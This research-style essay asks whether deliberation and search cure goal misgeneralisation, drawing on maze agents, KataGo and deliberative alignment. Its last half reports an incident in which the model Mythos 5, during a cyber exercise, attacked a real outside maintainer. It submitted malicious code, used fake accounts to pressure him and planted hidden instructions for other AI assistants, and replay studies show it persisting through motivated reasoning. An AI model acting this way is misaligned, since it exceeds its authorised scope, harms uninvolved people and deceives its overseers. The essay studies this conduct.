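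A search that relied on this value network would presumably have stopped the character at the wall, without the coin. It would have found the coin's value only by searching far enough ahead to reach the coin, where the game gives the reward. Outside games, a deployed system often has no such signal, so it has to deliberate using whatever version of the goal it has learned or been given as an instruction.

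Training can also leave the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Searching the maze for longer could not have settled whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, because both fitted every reward the mouse had earned.

More varied training can settle such questions in advance. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The version of keys and chests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) needed a larger share of unusual levels. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and unusual levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the mice collected too many keys unless about 10% of the levels were unusual.

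Their theory explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. Suppose a policy pursues the wrong goal but loses points only in a share α of the training levels, and at most 1 point in each. Its average score is then at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at this policy. The same policy can lose almost 1 point per level on average after training if nearly all the new levels are exceptions.

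Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained on the levels with the most regret, the gap between the program's score and the best possible score. A level where the mouse wastes time on spare keys has high regret, so it comes up more often. They prove that an ideal form of this training rules out goal misgeneralisation for any mix of the available levels. In practice it usually beat standard training, but one version did worse on keys and chests. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the highest score the program had achieved there. A mouse that always collects too many keys rarely achieves a high score, so the estimate was too low and the wasted time wasn't counted as regret. The same version worked very well when a solver supplied the true best scores.

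### Reasons to expect deliberation to help

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses AlphaGo Zero as a model for building AI systems that keep serving their intended purpose as they become more capable. AlphaGo Zero's network is a fast policy, and its search is an example of what Christiano calls amplification, a slower process that runs the policy many times to reach a better decision. Distillation then trains the policy on that decision, and the cycle repeats.

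If the first policy pursues the right goal, and neither amplification nor distillation changes that goal, the system still pursues it after any number of rounds. The policy doesn't have to encode why an action is good, because the slower process can work that out again each time. AlphaGo Zero satisfies part of this condition, since the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what the network predicts.

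Christiano does not recommend tree search for goals outside games. A search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve what people want, so a different process would have to amplify the policy. For example, a person might split a hard question into easier ones and consult copies of the policy about each. Researchers could try such a process in AlphaGo Zero's design.

In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader argues that distillation is the hardest part, because ordinary training of the policy and value networks guarantees nothing about what they learn. KataGo supports this concern, since it was trained on correct game results throughout and its network still misjudges large loops.

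Deliberative alignment, introduced by Guan and colleagues, applies a similar cycle to the safety rules of language models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the method. A capable reasoning model, the teacher, receives a request and the relevant safety policies, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A student model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so prompts don't need to include a long set of policies. Guan and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, while later projects had a stronger model teach a different one.

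A model trained only on examples of refusals may learn to refuse anything that resembles them, much as the mouse learned to collect keys. Deliberative alignment should make the model rely less on resemblance, because it is also trained to identify the rule and work out whether it applies. But the model has to recall the rule from its weights, and it learns the reasoning through distillation, so it could learn to write a familiar justification as automatically as a familiar refusal.

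The 2026 paper found that larger teachers gave safer answers on the training requests. It attributes the trained models' unsafe behaviour to the base model, the network before this training, and uses that finding to make answers safer at test time. If the attribution is right, the training adds a way of reasoning without fully removing the older habits. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) also uses test-time deliberation to make models follow written specifications more closely. Putting the specification in the prompt meets the first condition more fully, because the model can read the rule instead of recalling it.

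### How far the failures in Go carry over

Wang and colleagues concluded that search alone would not make KataGo fully robust, and their results suggest a more pessimistic argument. The goal in Go is exact and fixed, and a program can check whether a player achieved it by counting the final board. If ten million visits per move could not keep KataGo playing toward that goal, deliberation should do worse with a vague goal such as avoiding harm.

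This argument does not account for how KataGo failed. The program always had the right definition of winning, but it failed to find the right replies or misjudged who was ahead, like the mouse whose four-step search counted keys. None of its failures resembled those of the mouse that treated keys as a reward in themselves. KataGo's worst failures occurred only against an adversary or in very rare positions, and most became less common as it searched more.

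The gift attack exploits what is probably the closest thing in Go to a habit that persists when its reason no longer applies. KataGo gives up stones because it can usually recapture, and overlooks the rare case in which superko forbids this. Longer searches mostly corrected the error. Deliberation can recover the reason with fairly little computation when the goal is exact and the consequences come within a few moves.

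The Go results show that a program can have an exact definition of success and still judge its progress by learned habit. A language model that checks its own work can do the same.

Outside Go, such failures may not need an adversary. Suppose every legitimate approach to a task fails, and a language model keeps proposing new plans. If it wrongly approves 2% of the unacceptable plans it considers, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one of the first 50 such plans. A hard task can therefore lead a model to plans it misjudges, much as the adversary led KataGo to loops.

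Unlike KataGo, a language model can put the purpose of an action into words. But a model that can state the purpose when asked may still fail to use it while working on a task.

### The Mythos 5 replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

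In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026), the institute's summary of its investigation, reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had better information. They replayed the incident from just before it submitted the malicious code, using a simulator with no internet access to answer its commands.

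In long tasks, a model often continues from a summary of its earlier work, so Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. Another clarification removed the attack's practical purpose by stating that nothing in the target network used the maintainer's software, so the malicious code would not lead to the flag.

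The team then either let Mythos 5 continue the task or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

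Five other models also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios in which earlier attempts at an exercise had failed. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

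| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

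GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but mostly for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 held back because the attack was difficult, it might go ahead where the attack was easier.

### Why knowing about the harm did not stop the attack

Mythos 5 could describe the harm when asked, so it did not simply lack the information, but it may not have considered the harm while working. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the runs that continued the attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Those runs fail the second condition much as a search does when it never visits the right move.

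Järviniemi and colleagues put more weight on what they call "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them most. Every invalid argument they found favoured continuing the attack. In one, a model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer could not be a real outsider because a proper exercise would never require an attack on one.

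They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and so favoured conclusions that let it continue. Finishing a task is normally a way to help someone. If training has made it a goal in itself, the model is like the mouse that treats a key as a reward, and longer reasoning may only produce better excuses for continuing.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from questions the team asked Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. But when another model reviewed the new information in each run, it found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a connection in 1. The answers therefore moved against most of the evidence. This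 shift also makes the gap between answers and behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the harm at the start might have answered differently a few steps later.

Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A direct question gives the model a standard and prompts the model to apply it, which its own reasoning during the task may not do. Similarly, Tsui found that adding "Wait" led models to correct errors they would otherwise have left alone. A system could therefore ask the model about possible harm before each action that affects the outside world. But this check might become less effective as the attack continued, since the model's answers got worse.

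The edited summary may also have encouraged the attack. Even with every clarification, it listed the model's working account, the malicious files and a ranked set of next steps that included submitting the code. Mythos 5 may have been following its own notes. This would help explain why an explicit order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, while facts that implied the same order stopped it in none. This only partly excuses the model, because one of those facts was that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.

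Mythos 5 might instead have recognised the replay as a simulation, in which case it would have been right that nobody could come to harm. This probably explains little, since only 9% of its runs included reasoning that the replies to its commands might be simulated. Awareness of testing makes the newer Anthropic models harder to judge. They attacked much less often but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so their better results could reflect better values or better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated.

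All these explanations rely heavily on the models' own answers and written reasoning, which may not show what determined their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also lacked detailed information about how the models were trained.

Two further replays could help separate the explanations. One would keep all 16 clarifications but delete the attack plan from the summary. If Mythos 5 stopped targeting the maintainer, its notes were probably a major cause. The other would keep the plan but open an easy, legitimate route to the flag. If pressure to finish the task was driving the attack, Mythos 5 should then usually leave the maintainer alone.
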